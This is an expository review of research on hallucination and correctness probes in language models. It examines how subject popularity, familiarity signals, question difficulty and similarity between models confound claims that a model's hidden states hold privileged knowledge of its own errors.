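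The type of question could also contribute. The ratio of correct answers to associated errors may differ among the four relations, and the last token's hidden state almost certainly encodes whether the prompt asks for a date or a spouse. Cheang and colleagues do not describe balancing the relations across the groups.

Their fine-tuning experiment supports the main argument without relying on a probe. They trained LLaMA to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep giving its correct answers. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. The training taught it to refuse when it recalled little about the subject, which gave it no way to pick out the associated errors.

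The popularity of the answer can also mislead a detector. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. Depending on the dataset, about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the correct answer, such as a better-known director. This tendency is weaker than their summary suggests, since for films the median wrong answer was much less popular than the median correct one.

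Ni and colleagues also found that models can be more confident in a wrong answer that often appears alongside the subject. Among Llama-3-8B's errors on songs, confidence had a correlation of 0.46 with the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the song and the answer, after controlling for the popularity of each. For basketball players' birthplaces the correlation was −0.10, so the pattern does not hold everywhere. They studied answer probabilities and did not train probes, but a probe trained on the hidden state after the answer could also use these features. A baseline using only the subject's popularity would not reveal this.

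### Familiarity as an internal signal

Information about popularity is easy to find inside a model. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, predicted basketball players' popularity from Llama 2 models' attention to their names. The rank correlation with actual popularity was at least 0.65 for all three model sizes. This alone does not show that models use this information when they answer.

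Stronger evidence comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?* They studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that approximate a hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Most directions are inactive for any given input. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. For each direction, they computed

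separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

They scored each direction by its lowest separation across the four entity types and chose the one with the highest score. They found a direction for unknown entities in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. For example, the "known" direction is active for LeBron James, and the "unknown" direction is active for an invented player called Wilson Brown.

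These familiarity signals help determine whether the model answers, so they are more than patterns that an outside classifier can detect. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" direction in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening it also reduced attention to the entity's name in the parts of the model that extract facts, even when the entity was known.

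A model can recognize a subject and still answer incorrectly about it. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "known" direction in a question about Wilson Brown, the model invented an answer instead of refusing. They had raised the familiarity signal without adding any knowledge. Their definition of "known" also makes familiarity look closer to correctness than it is, because it excludes entities for which the model gets one fact right and several wrong. Such entities are good test cases for separating familiarity from correctness.

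They also searched for a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers directly, using hidden states from just before the answer and excluding refusals. In Gemma's 2-billion-parameter chat model, the best direction had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, which suggests it represents something like uncertainty. But the main results don't compare it with a popularity-only predictor. The questions covered both famous and obscure entities, so popularity could account for part of the 0.73.

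Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, compared a probe with entity popularity. Their probe, KEEN, estimates the share of questions about an entity that a model will answer correctly. It takes the hidden states at the end of the entity's name in the sentence "This document describes [subject]", averages them over three layers and applies a logistic classifier. Gottesman and Geva trained and tested it on 3,472 subjects from PopQA, averaging about five questions each.

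Across six models, KEEN's estimates had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the number of Wikipedia page views. This comparison understates how well popularity predicts accuracy, because a few extremely famous subjects dominate raw page views and weaken an ordinary correlation. In a related test on biographies written by Vicuna 13B, reported in a footnote, popularity's correlation with factual accuracy was 0.37 with raw views but 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, almost equal to KEEN's 0.66. Gottesman and Geva say that KEEN had the higher correlation in every other case, but they don't give those logarithmic scores. KEEN's true advantage over popularity is therefore probably smaller than their main results suggest.

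A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that KEEN detects more than fame. The researchers trained Llama 2-7b on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 subjects, one at a time. On average, accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18. Training improved the model's knowledge of the subject without making the subject more famous, so popularity can't explain the increases.

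The same training made the model's answers about other subjects worse, and the probe failed to predict their correctness. For 85 subjects that Gottesman and Geva selected because their scores had not followed the drop, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the KEEN score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. When the researchers copied hidden states from an intermediate layer to the second-last layer, bypassing most of the later layers, the model regained almost all the lost accuracy. The information was still present, but the later layers had prevented the model from using it. A high KEEN score can therefore mean that the model has stored information about a subject, even if it answers most questions about it wrongly.

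Even when KEEN works well, it can't identify individual errors, because the probe never receives the question and so gives every question about a subject the same score. In Gottesman and Geva's example, an estimate that a model will be 55% accurate about Napoleon doesn't show whether it can name his military academy.

### Testing familiarity with old and new headlines

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, used BBC headlines to test whether hidden states indicate that a query was in a model's training data. Headlines from 2020 were the seen group, because Llama 2's training text very probably covered them. Headlines from 2024, after the model's release, were the unseen group. Each query asked for more details about the story. A classifier on the hidden state at the end of the query told the groups apart with about 80% accuracy.

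In this design, date fully predicts familiarity, because every seen headline is from 2020 and every unseen one is from 2024. Ji and colleagues tried to match the two groups on length and, using sentence embeddings, on meaning. This should reduce differences in general topic, though they don't say how close the match was. It can't remove all signs of the year, since many 2020 headlines concern the pandemic and the 2024 ones contain newer names and events. A classifier could learn these differences from the text alone, and Ji and colleagues report no text-only classifier for this test.

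A newer model whose training text covers both years would be a useful control. If a probe on its hidden states separated the headlines equally well, the 80% could simply reflect their dates. Even if this control ruled out dates as the explanation, the result would concern only familiarity, because the labels record whether the model probably saw a story, not whether it described the story correctly.

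In their larger experiment, the classifier did predict the quality of Llama 2's responses, with an average accuracy of 84% across 15 kinds of task. It beat two methods that asked the model whether it could answer, and another based on how predictable the query was to the model. None of these comparisons controls for popularity. The words that most influenced the predictions included unfamiliar names and terms such as "amniotes", as one would expect if the classifier relied partly on familiarity.

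### Controlling for popularity

The simplest control is a predictor that receives only the subject's popularity. It should use the logarithm of page views, or be scored with a metric such as AUROC that depends only on their order, to avoid the problem in KEEN's main comparison. Cheang and colleagues provide the most informative example because they score popularity separately on each kind of error. Popularity works almost as well as a probe on one kind and fails on the other, a difference that a pooled figure would have hidden.

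To see how much a probe relies on popularity, researchers can divide the subjects into bands of similar popularity and compute AUROC within each band, as they could with topics, because a popularity-only score doesn't show this. With equal numbers of questions from Cheang and colleagues' top and bottom bands, a predictor given only the band would have an AUROC of 0.79 overall, but 0.5 within either band.

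*SpanUQ* (2026) tests a predictor on a related task, using Qwen3-14B's hidden states to estimate the uncertainty of individual passages in generated biographies. AUROC was 0.953 for people whose Wikipedia pages get more than 100,000 views a month and 0.937 for those with fewer than 10,000. Each score was computed within one popularity band, so differences in fame between the bands can't explain it. But the target was uncertainty, and a model can be certain of a wrong answer. If a model consistently said Obama was born in Chicago, a perfect estimate of its uncertainty would be low and would not flag the error.

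Balancing popularity between the training and test questions is a different procedure, and it doesn't stop a detector from using popularity as a shortcut. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) splits PopQA this way and also ensures that the two sets share no entities or question templates. This is a sensible way to test on a representative range of subjects, but a detector can still learn that answers about famous subjects are usually right, and that rule will work equally well on the test set.

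The strictest test would compare questions about the same subject, which holds both popularity and general familiarity constant. A probe would have to score the facts about Napoleon that the model gets right higher than those it gets wrong. KEEN would score exactly 0.5 because it doesn't receive the question, but its dataset has about five questions per subject and would suit a test of probes that do. Researchers would also have to control for the relation, since a model may be better at birthplaces than at military academies, whoever the subject is.

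Page views and similar counts are rough measures of how much of a model's training text covers a subject. Another language model may provide a better measure, because it was probably trained on much of the same text. Ji and colleagues found that hidden states from Mistral-7B predicted Llama 2's failures almost as well as Llama 2's own hidden states did. On question answering, accuracy was 81.0% with Mistral-7B's states and 82.6% with Llama 2's. On three other tasks, the gap was between 1.7 and 3.8 percentage points. Much of the information their classifier used was therefore also available from a model that didn't produce the answers.

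## Another model's hidden states: is there anything only the model itself can tell?

Ji and colleagues' result with Mistral-7B suggests a stronger control baseline than a small encoder or a count of page views. Researchers can train two probes on the same correctness labels to predict the errors of one model, the target. A self-probe uses the target's own hidden states, and an external probe uses the hidden states of a different model that reads the questions but doesn't answer them.

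An external probe, trained on another model's hidden states, learns from the same labels as the self-probe and can use nearly all the information about the question, including how famous a name is when a small encoder doesn't recognise it. If the self-probe still does better, its lead may well come from information specific to the answering model. A tie is harder to interpret, because models tend to learn the same facts, and signs in one model's hidden states that it lacks a fact can help predict another model's errors.

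### Two models with different training text

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of this kind in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained language models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. To create the labels, they sampled and graded 30 answers to each training question. They fine-tuned the whole model, so their predictors were more flexible than a probe that reads fixed hidden states.

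P(IK) might only track how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture. One had trained on four copies of a high-quality collection of text, the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. On TriviaQA, A alone answered 650 questions correctly, and B alone answered 826. Questions like these, which only one of two models gets right, form a disagreement subset. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that it alone got right than on those that only the other got right (0.463 versus 0.408 for A, and 0.477 versus 0.409 for B).

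General difficulty can't produce this pattern, because each model favours the questions it can answer. But each predictor could have learned its own model's strong and weak subjects from the labels, and that can produce the pattern.

A further experiment removes this explanation by training a predictor from each model on each set of labels. The table gives the AUROC.

| Predictor built from | Predicting A's correctness | Predicting B's correctness |
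|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Model B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Of the two models, only B has an advantage in predicting itself. Kadavath and colleagues call this result "mixed but encouraging", and they found much the same on the disagreement subset.

The asymmetry doesn't have to mean that only B has inside information. B might be a slightly better predictor of anyone's correctness, which would raise its lead on its own labels and hide A's lead on A's. Averaging the two leads cancels such a difference:

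average self-lead = ½ × [(A on A − B on A) + (B on B − A on B)]

"B on A" is the AUROC of the predictor built from B when it predicts A's correctness. The average self-advantage is ½ × (0.000 + 0.026) = 0.013. The table is equally consistent with a small self-advantage of 0.013 for both models and a larger one for B alone. With one training run per cell, the apparent advantage could also be noise.

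### Predictors trained on other models' records

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made the same comparison with newer models and reached a more sceptical conclusion. They also trained whole language models as predictors, using about 10,000 graded answers for each and testing them on about 3,500 more. Most of their questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

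When both models could read Llama3-70B's answers, Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether they were correct better than Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.875 compared with 0.788. Qwen scores higher on MMLU (83.5% against 78.3%), so it more often answered correctly itself and could detect a wrong answer.

A model that judges its own answers has another handicap, because a false belief that causes a wrong answer will also lead the model to approve it. Xiao and colleagues asked five smaller models whether answers were correct, without training them for the task. Qwen3-8B judged the other four models' answers better than those models judged their own, by 0.10 to 0.24 AUROC.

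Similar results have appeared for long answers. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers to find the token where a false passage begins. Classifiers using another model's hidden states could match or beat those using the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, even when the other model was smaller. One of the three test sets contains only 57 such tokens, so its evidence is weak. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that probes on an observer model's hidden states detect errors by six different text-generating models, but it doesn't test probes on those models' own hidden states, so it can't show what an observer misses.

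These comparisons are useful for building error detectors, but they are weaker evidence about self-knowledge because an observer that reads the answer can check it. Xiao and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only the question. Llama3-70B predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues present these similar accuracies as evidence that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

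Accuracy is a poor measure here because Llama answers about 78% of the exam correctly, so always predicting "right" would do as well as either model. The AUROC scores in the paper's appendix are more informative. In each pair below, one model predicted both models' correctness better than the other did.

| Models compared | Better predictor's lead on its own labels | Other model's lead on its own labels | Average self-lead |
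|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | +0.031 | −0.006 | +0.013 |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | +0.042 | −0.032 | +0.005 |
| Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | +0.025 | −0.007 | +0.009 |

The quality of the predictor matters more than whether it is predicting itself. But all three averages are positive and about as large as the one from 2022. Each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the experiment can rule out a large self-advantage but not one of about 0.01.

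Xiao and colleagues then trained a single predictor, built from Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight models and compared it with eight predictors, each trained on one model's answers. The general predictor was better for every target on MMLU, with an average accuracy of 82.9% against 80.7% and an AUROC higher by 0.041. It even predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own graded answers (0.867 against 0.835). For Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the general predictor reached 0.876 without training on that model's answers, while a predictor trained on them reached 0.853.

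Xiao and colleagues matched the general predictor's training set to those of the eight separate predictors combined, so it was trained on eight times as many graded answers as any one of them. Its input also included the answers, and more examples would make it better at checking them. When the researchers removed the answers, it was still about two percentage points more accurate than the separate predictors, which suggests that the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. A record of other models' results can therefore be more useful than access to the target model, but this doesn't show that the target's hidden states contain no extra information.

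### Three models predicting one another

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison with probes on fixed hidden states. The probes predicted whether three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered correctly. Each model's hidden states were also used to predict the correctness of the other two models' answers. Qwen3-Embedding-8B only supplied hidden states, since it turns text into vectors and doesn't answer questions.

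The factual questions came from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and the models had to answer them from memory. The mathematical questions came from MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM1K, a set of about 1,000 school-level word problems. The models always generated the most probable next token. A factual answer counted as correct if it contained any accepted form of the reference answer, and the official scripts for MATH and GSM1K graded the mathematical answers.

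Ashuach and colleagues took hidden states from the last token of the question at every fifth layer and trained a logistic classifier on each. They averaged the AUROC over layers and computed

premium gap = AUROC of the self-probe − AUROC of the best external probe

Choosing the best of three external probes after seeing the scores slightly favours the outsiders, so a positive gap is, if anything, an underestimate.

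On the full test sets, Gemma's self-probe led by about 0.02 on each factual dataset. Llama and Qwen had no notable lead, and no model had one in mathematics. Gemma's hidden states were usually the best external source for predicting whether the other two models answered correctly, so its lead may only reflect better representations of the questions.

Ashuach and colleagues argue that these ties could hide real self-knowledge. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 72% (MATH) to 83% (HotpotQA) of the questions. If Gemma's hidden states indicate whether Gemma will succeed, a probe can use them to predict Llama's correctness too, because Llama usually succeeds on the same questions. This external probe might then match Llama's self-probe even if Llama's hidden states contained information about its own correctness that no other model's hidden states contain.

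### Where the models disagree

They trained the probes on all the training questions, as before, but scored them only on questions where the target and the external model had opposite results. On this disagreement subset, Gemma's success no longer coincides with Llama's. The subsets for the factual datasets contain 805 to 2,320 questions, depending on the dataset and model pair. The table gives the premium gap in AUROC.

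| Target and test questions | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, all | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Llama, all | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| Qwen, all | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.011 |
| Gemma, disagreement | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 | −0.035 |
| Llama, disagreement | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 | +0.012 |
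| Qwen, disagreement | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 | −0.060 |

All nine factual gaps are positive on the disagreement subsets, and Ashuach and colleagues found each of them statistically significant. Small neural networks in place of the logistic classifiers gave similar results. (The significance tests treat the ten rounds of cross-validation as independent, although they share most of their training data, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.)

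The paper describes the factual gap as about 5%, which is easy to misread as 0.05 AUROC. The percentage is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

gap closed = (self − best external) / (1 − best external)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap is 0.034 and the share is 6.8%. Together these imply that the external probe scored about 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and the self-probe about 0.53, which is barely better.

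By the same calculation, all nine self-probes score between about 0.50 and 0.57 AUROC on the disagreement subsets, compared with roughly 0.75 to 0.80 on the full test sets. Removing the questions on which models agree therefore eliminates most of the probes' advantage over chance. The average factual gap is 0.022 AUROC.

The gap also depends on the layer. It is close to zero or slightly negative in early layers, becomes reliably positive around layers 10 to 15, and grows in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues connect this to the gradual retrieval of facts from the model's memory. With the best layer instead of the average, the largest gap is 0.081, again for Gemma on TriviaQA.

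They also added Qwen-3-32B, a much larger model, both as a target and as a source of hidden states. As a target, it had no lead on the full test sets. On the disagreement subsets, its average gap was 0.022 on TriviaQA, 0.015 on HotpotQA and zero on Mintaka. Adding its hidden states as a source left every factual gap for the three smaller models unchanged to three decimal places, so it apparently was never the best external source for those questions.

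The negative result in mathematics rests almost entirely on MATH. GSM1K has only 142 to 216 questions in each disagreement subset, so the standard error of an AUROC is around 0.04, too large to detect a gap of 0.02. MATH has more than 2,500 questions per subset, and the gaps there are between −0.011 and −0.004.

Ashuach and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a mathematical problem lies in its structure, which any capable model can read. Timing could also explain the result. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question, but the model writes up to 2,048 tokens of working before it reaches an answer. If it makes a mistake partway through, that earlier hidden state may contain no sign of it. A factual answer is at most 32 tokens long, and the model may already have retrieved it, or failed to, by the end of the question.

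### Can the disagreement subset create the gap?

The case for privileged knowledge now depends on the disagreement subsets, which put the external probe at a disadvantage. If Gemma is the external model and Llama the target, the subset contains only questions that exactly one of them answers correctly. A sign that Gemma is right helps an external probe predict Llama's correctness on the full test set, but misleads it on this subset, where Llama is wrong whenever Gemma is right.

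Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions, each gets 500 right, and they agree on 80% of the questions. The self-probe can detect only whether a question looks easy, which is question-side information. The external probe can detect only a sign that the external model will succeed. This sign is present for 75% of the questions that model gets right and 25% of those it gets wrong.

| Result | Questions | Looks easy | Sign of external model's success |
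|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 400 | 275 | 300 |
| Only target right | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Only external model right | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 400 | 125 | 100 |

For a yes-or-no signal,

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of right answers with the signal − share of wrong answers with it)

On the full set, each signal is present for 325 of the target's 500 right answers and 175 of its 500 wrong ones, so both probes score ½ + ½ × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.65. On the disagreement subset, the self-probe scores 0.50 because easy-looking questions are equally common among right and wrong answers. The external probe scores ½ + ½ × (0.25 − 0.75) = 0.25.

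The premium gap rose from 0 to 0.25, although the target's hidden states contain no information about its own success beyond what any reader could see. The published gaps are far smaller, so a much weaker sign could produce them. If the sign appeared with 52% of the external model's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones, the external probe would score 0.48 on the disagreement subset and the gap would be 0.02.

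Ashuach and colleagues didn't train on disagreement subsets because a probe could then have learned to treat the external model's success as a sign that the target model is wrong. But a probe trained on all questions learns to treat it as a sign that the target model is right, and scoring that probe on the disagreement subset penalises it for this.

In their appendix, they answer a different objection, that questions near the limit of a model's ability might produce unusual hidden states that happen to favour self-probes. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt both probes equally, but external probes lose more. The inversion would also make external probes lose more, so this reply doesn't help rule it out. The extra loss is also small. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the published figures imply that the self-probe fell from about 0.75 to 0.53 and the external probe from about 0.73 to 0.50.

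A few external probes seem to have scored slightly below 0.5; the figures imply about 0.48 for Gemma on HotpotQA, for example. A signal pointing the wrong way would produce such scores, but so could sampling error. The growth of the gap across layers doesn't settle the question either, because a sign of the external model's success would presumably develop in the middle layers too.

The inversion can't explain the gap unless some model has inside information. In the example, the external model's hidden states contained a sign of that model's own success, which is model-specific information. The inversion could lead us to credit this information to the wrong model or overestimate its value. If two models had equally good signs of their own success, up to half of the gap could come from the target's sign helping the self-probe, and the rest from the external model's sign hurting the external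 probe.

The embedding model provides the best evidence that the inversion is not the whole explanation. It gives no answers, so it has no record of successes that could run opposite to the target's. The premium gap compares the self-probe with the best external probe, and the embedding model was one of the candidates, so every factual self-probe must have beaten it. But the self-probes already had a small lead over the embedding model on the full factual test sets, perhaps only because its vectors describe the questions less well. Ashuach and colleagues also don't say which questions they used to score the embedding model, which has no disagreement subset of its own because it gives no answers to compare with the target's.

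The existing data are enough to remove the inversion. A probe that predicts Llama's correctness from Gemma's hidden states could be scored on questions where Llama and Qwen disagree. Gemma would get some of these right along with Llama and others along with Qwen, so a sign that Gemma is right would no longer be wrong about Llama by construction. Alternatively, a probe could be trained on Llama's and Gemma's hidden states together and scored on the full test set. If it beat a probe on Gemma's alone by more than adding another outside model's hidden states would, Llama's would be contributing something that other models' lack.

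A disagreement subset can distort the self-probe's score as well. Llama's self-probe on MATH scored only about 0.4, judging by the published figures, and the best external probe was about as poor. Both probes ranked the questions that Llama got right below those it got wrong. To see how this can happen, suppose the target's result and the external model's are independent once we know how hard the question is. Among the questions where they disagree,

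odds that the target is the one that is right = odds(target right) / odds(external model right)

where odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Suppose the target gets 80% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, while a stronger model gets 97% and 50%. The ratio is about 0.12 for easy questions and 0.43 for hard ones. The target's share of the wins is therefore larger on hard questions, and a probe that correctly reads difficulty will rank the disagreement subset backwards. Disagreement subsets remove the effect of difficulty only if it changes both models' odds by the same factor.

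### What the remaining advantage might be

If self-probes do have a small factual advantage, it could come from the recall and familiarity signals that Cheang and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues studied. Models learn different facts about obscure people, and a model's own hidden states are the natural place to check whether it has learned anything about a particular person. Ashuach and colleagues favour this explanation. The advantage would then be model-specific, but a probe that relies on these signals would still miss confident errors about familiar subjects.

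One of their tests supports this reading. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, put these into a sentence of the form "This text discusses [A], [B], and [C]", and gave the target that sentence instead of the question. They then trained probes on the resulting hidden states to predict whether the target had answered the original question correctly. Even without the question's wording, these probes kept much of the original probe's margin over chance on the three factual datasets: 54% on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA.

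MATH kept 76%, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" reveal a problem's topic and level. GSM1K fell to chance, which makes sense because the everyday nouns in its word problems, such as "savings account", give few such clues.

Names and nouns reveal the topic to any reader, and they also activate whatever the target model has learned about them, so this test can't separate information in the question from information specific to the model. It also used the full test sets. Repeating it on the disagreement subsets, with external models reading the same stripped sentences, would show whether the self-probe's small lead comes from what the target model has learned about the names.

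The size of any self-advantage also depends on which other models are used for comparison. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reviews a dispute over whether models predict their own outputs better than other models can. Some researchers found that they do. Critics replied that models predict each other better the more alike they are, and that every model is most like itself. After controlling for similarity, the critics found no additional advantage. Results remain mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how each would behave if a prompt were different, and each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself.

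The same argument applies to probes. Gemma, Llama and Qwen come from different companies, while the two models that Kadavath and colleagues compared shared an architecture and some of their training text. Testing probes on a series of models increasingly similar to the target, ending with a copy trained from a different random start, would show how quickly the advantage of using the target's own hidden states shrinks. If a probe on the near-copy did as well as one on the target, the information would still concern what models of that kind have learned, but it would not be available only from the target's hidden states.

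Another possibility is that self-probes detect the model's opinion of its answer, which may be wrong. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this with four models of up to 14 billion parameters. For each mathematics or film question, Lu selected one right and one wrong answer from the same model and asked the model whether each was correct. The informative cases were right answers the model confidently rejected and wrong answers it confidently endorsed. A direction in the hidden states that tracks truth should score the rejected right answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones.

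Lu fitted directions to correctness labels in one subject and tested them in the other. In all eight comparisons, the endorsed wrong answers scored higher. Lu's selection has the same drawback as a disagreement subset. The model's opinion is wrong in every selected case, so any influence it has on the score favors the wrong answer. The result shows that the model's opinion strongly influences the directions, but they may still contain information about correctness.

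Lu used hidden states from the end of the answer, whereas Ashuach and colleagues used those from the end of the question, before the target had written an answer. Their self-probes might still detect how confident the target is in the answer it is about to give. A probe on another model's hidden states would have trouble detecting that confidence, so the self-probe could have an advantage, though not on errors that the target makes confidently.

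## Question difficulty: simple features, transfer tests and comparisons within one question

Some questions are hard for almost any model, and a probe that recognised them could predict errors without using information specific to the model it reads. Difficulty also includes much of what the earlier controls measured separately, because obscure subjects and open-ended questions are harder for models in general. To separate difficulty from model-specific information, researchers have predicted errors from the question alone, tested probes on subjects absent from their training data, and compared right and wrong answers to the same question.

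### A control that scored close to 50%

*FACTCHECKMATE* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024) includes an early attempt to rule out difficulty. Its system predicts whether a model will answer wrongly and, if so, adjusts the model's hidden state before the model starts to write. The predictor is a small neural network whose input is the average of the hidden states over the question's tokens. For Llama 2-7b, its accuracy was 72% on NQ-open (questions answerable from Wikipedia), 73% on MedMCQA (questions from medical entrance exams) and 66% on GSM8K (school-level word problems).

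Alnuhait and colleagues recognised that the network might only be detecting hard questions. To check, they trained the same kind of network on Llama 2-7b's word embeddings, the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each token before its first layer. Accuracy on MedMCQA fell from 72.9% to 52.3%, close to chance. They concluded that question difficulty played no part in the original result.

The experiment supports a much narrower conclusion, because the control tests only whether the mix of words in a question predicts one model's errors on one dataset. An average of word embeddings ignores word order, so "Does drug A raise the level of drug B?" has the same average as the question with the drugs swapped. It also ignores what a word means in context. MedMCQA's questions all come from the same kind of exam, so their wording probably predicts errors less well than the wording of general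 trivia questions does. The dataset was also small, with 1,400 training questions and 300 test questions listed. With 300 test questions, the 95% interval around 52.3% reaches up to about 58%.

The 72.9% is itself hard to interpret because it stayed the same when the researchers removed the last one or two tokens of each question. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the score for Llama 2-7b was 91.7% whether they removed one, two or three tokens. Accuracies can repeat when a classifier predicts the same label for nearly every question, and such a classifier still scores well if that label is much more common. Alnuhait and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers in the training data, but all the models shared one test set, which can't be balanced for every model unless each gets half of it right. AUROC scores for both classifiers would have avoided this problem.

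Later controls that also see only the question score well above chance. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) predicted six models' correctness on TriviaQA from the question text with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.90. They trained on tens of thousands of varied questions and represented each one with a modern text encoder that accounts for word order and context.

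Word order can't be the whole explanation, though. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used TF-IDF, which counts words, gives rare ones more weight and mostly ignores order. It still predicted success on mathematics problems with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.72. When one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave a single answer, the number of words in the problem predicted success better (0.73) than a linear probe on the hidden states (0.68). The near-50% result is probably due largely to the choice of MedMCQA and the small training set.

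### A direction learned on trivia

A text classifier can do well on one dataset by learning which topics a model is bad at. That advantage should disappear on a new dataset, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used this as their main argument that probes detect something deeper.

They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and took the hidden state at the last token of each question. Instead of fitting a logistic classifier, they averaged the hidden states for the questions that the model went on to answer correctly, and separately for those it got wrong. If these averages are μ₁ and μ₀, the correctness direction and the score of a new hidden state h are

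w = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. They learned w on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. These ask for the birth years of notable people, the countries that cities belong to, the winners of Olympic gold medals, the results of short calculations such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and the answers to GSM8K's word problems.

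For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. They also trained two text classifiers on the same TriviaQA labels, using 3,072-number vectors from an OpenAI text encoder. One was logistic and the other used boosted trees, a more flexible method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The table shows the average AUROC over the six models.

| Test questions | Direction from hidden states | Text, logistic | Text, boosted trees | Stated confidence |
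|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Short calculations | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA itself, boosted trees beat the direction for all six models, by 0.03 to 0.11. The direction did better on four of the five new datasets. The paper calls it the strongest method on all four, but its table contains two exceptions. For Qwen 2.5 7B on medals, the logistic text classifier scored 0.622 and the direction 0.586. For Llama 3.3 70B on short calculations, the model's stated confidence scored 0.913 and the direction 0.835.

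Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text classifiers had learned spurious correlations, while the hidden states contain a "genuine, transferable signal of self-competence". The first conclusion is convincing, because a classifier that has learned which trivia topics a model is bad at has little useful information when every question asks for a birth year. The second doesn't follow, because information about the question can also transfer.

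### How difficulty can transfer

The subject's fame is the obvious candidate for a shortcut, since it can help predict whether a model answers correctly about general trivia, birth years and cities. A direction that separated well-known subjects from obscure ones would therefore work on all three datasets. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest.

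Another result fits this explanation. When the researchers learned a separate direction on each of the smaller datasets, most of these directions were nearly at right angles to one another, so they had little in common. The main exceptions were the directions for cities and birth years, which resembled each other and the one from TriviaQA. Within the cities and birth-years datasets, the questions differ mainly in the name, so how well known the name is probably has a large effect on whether the model answers correctly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues accept that some of the other directions reflect cues specific to their datasets.

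The short calculations have no famous subjects, but their difficulty is still visible in the question, since adding long numbers is harder than adding 5 and 2. Counting the digits would give a simple baseline for this dataset.

The text may contain these cues even though the text classifiers transfer poorly. Boosted trees fitted the TriviaQA questions better than the logistic classifier but did worse on four of the five new datasets. The direction comes from a still simpler method, which has less room to fit peculiarities of the training set, so part of its advantage may come from the method and not from the hidden states. Subtracting averages of the OpenAI vectors in the same way would test this. Another model's hidden states would provide a better test, since they would also contain information about fame.

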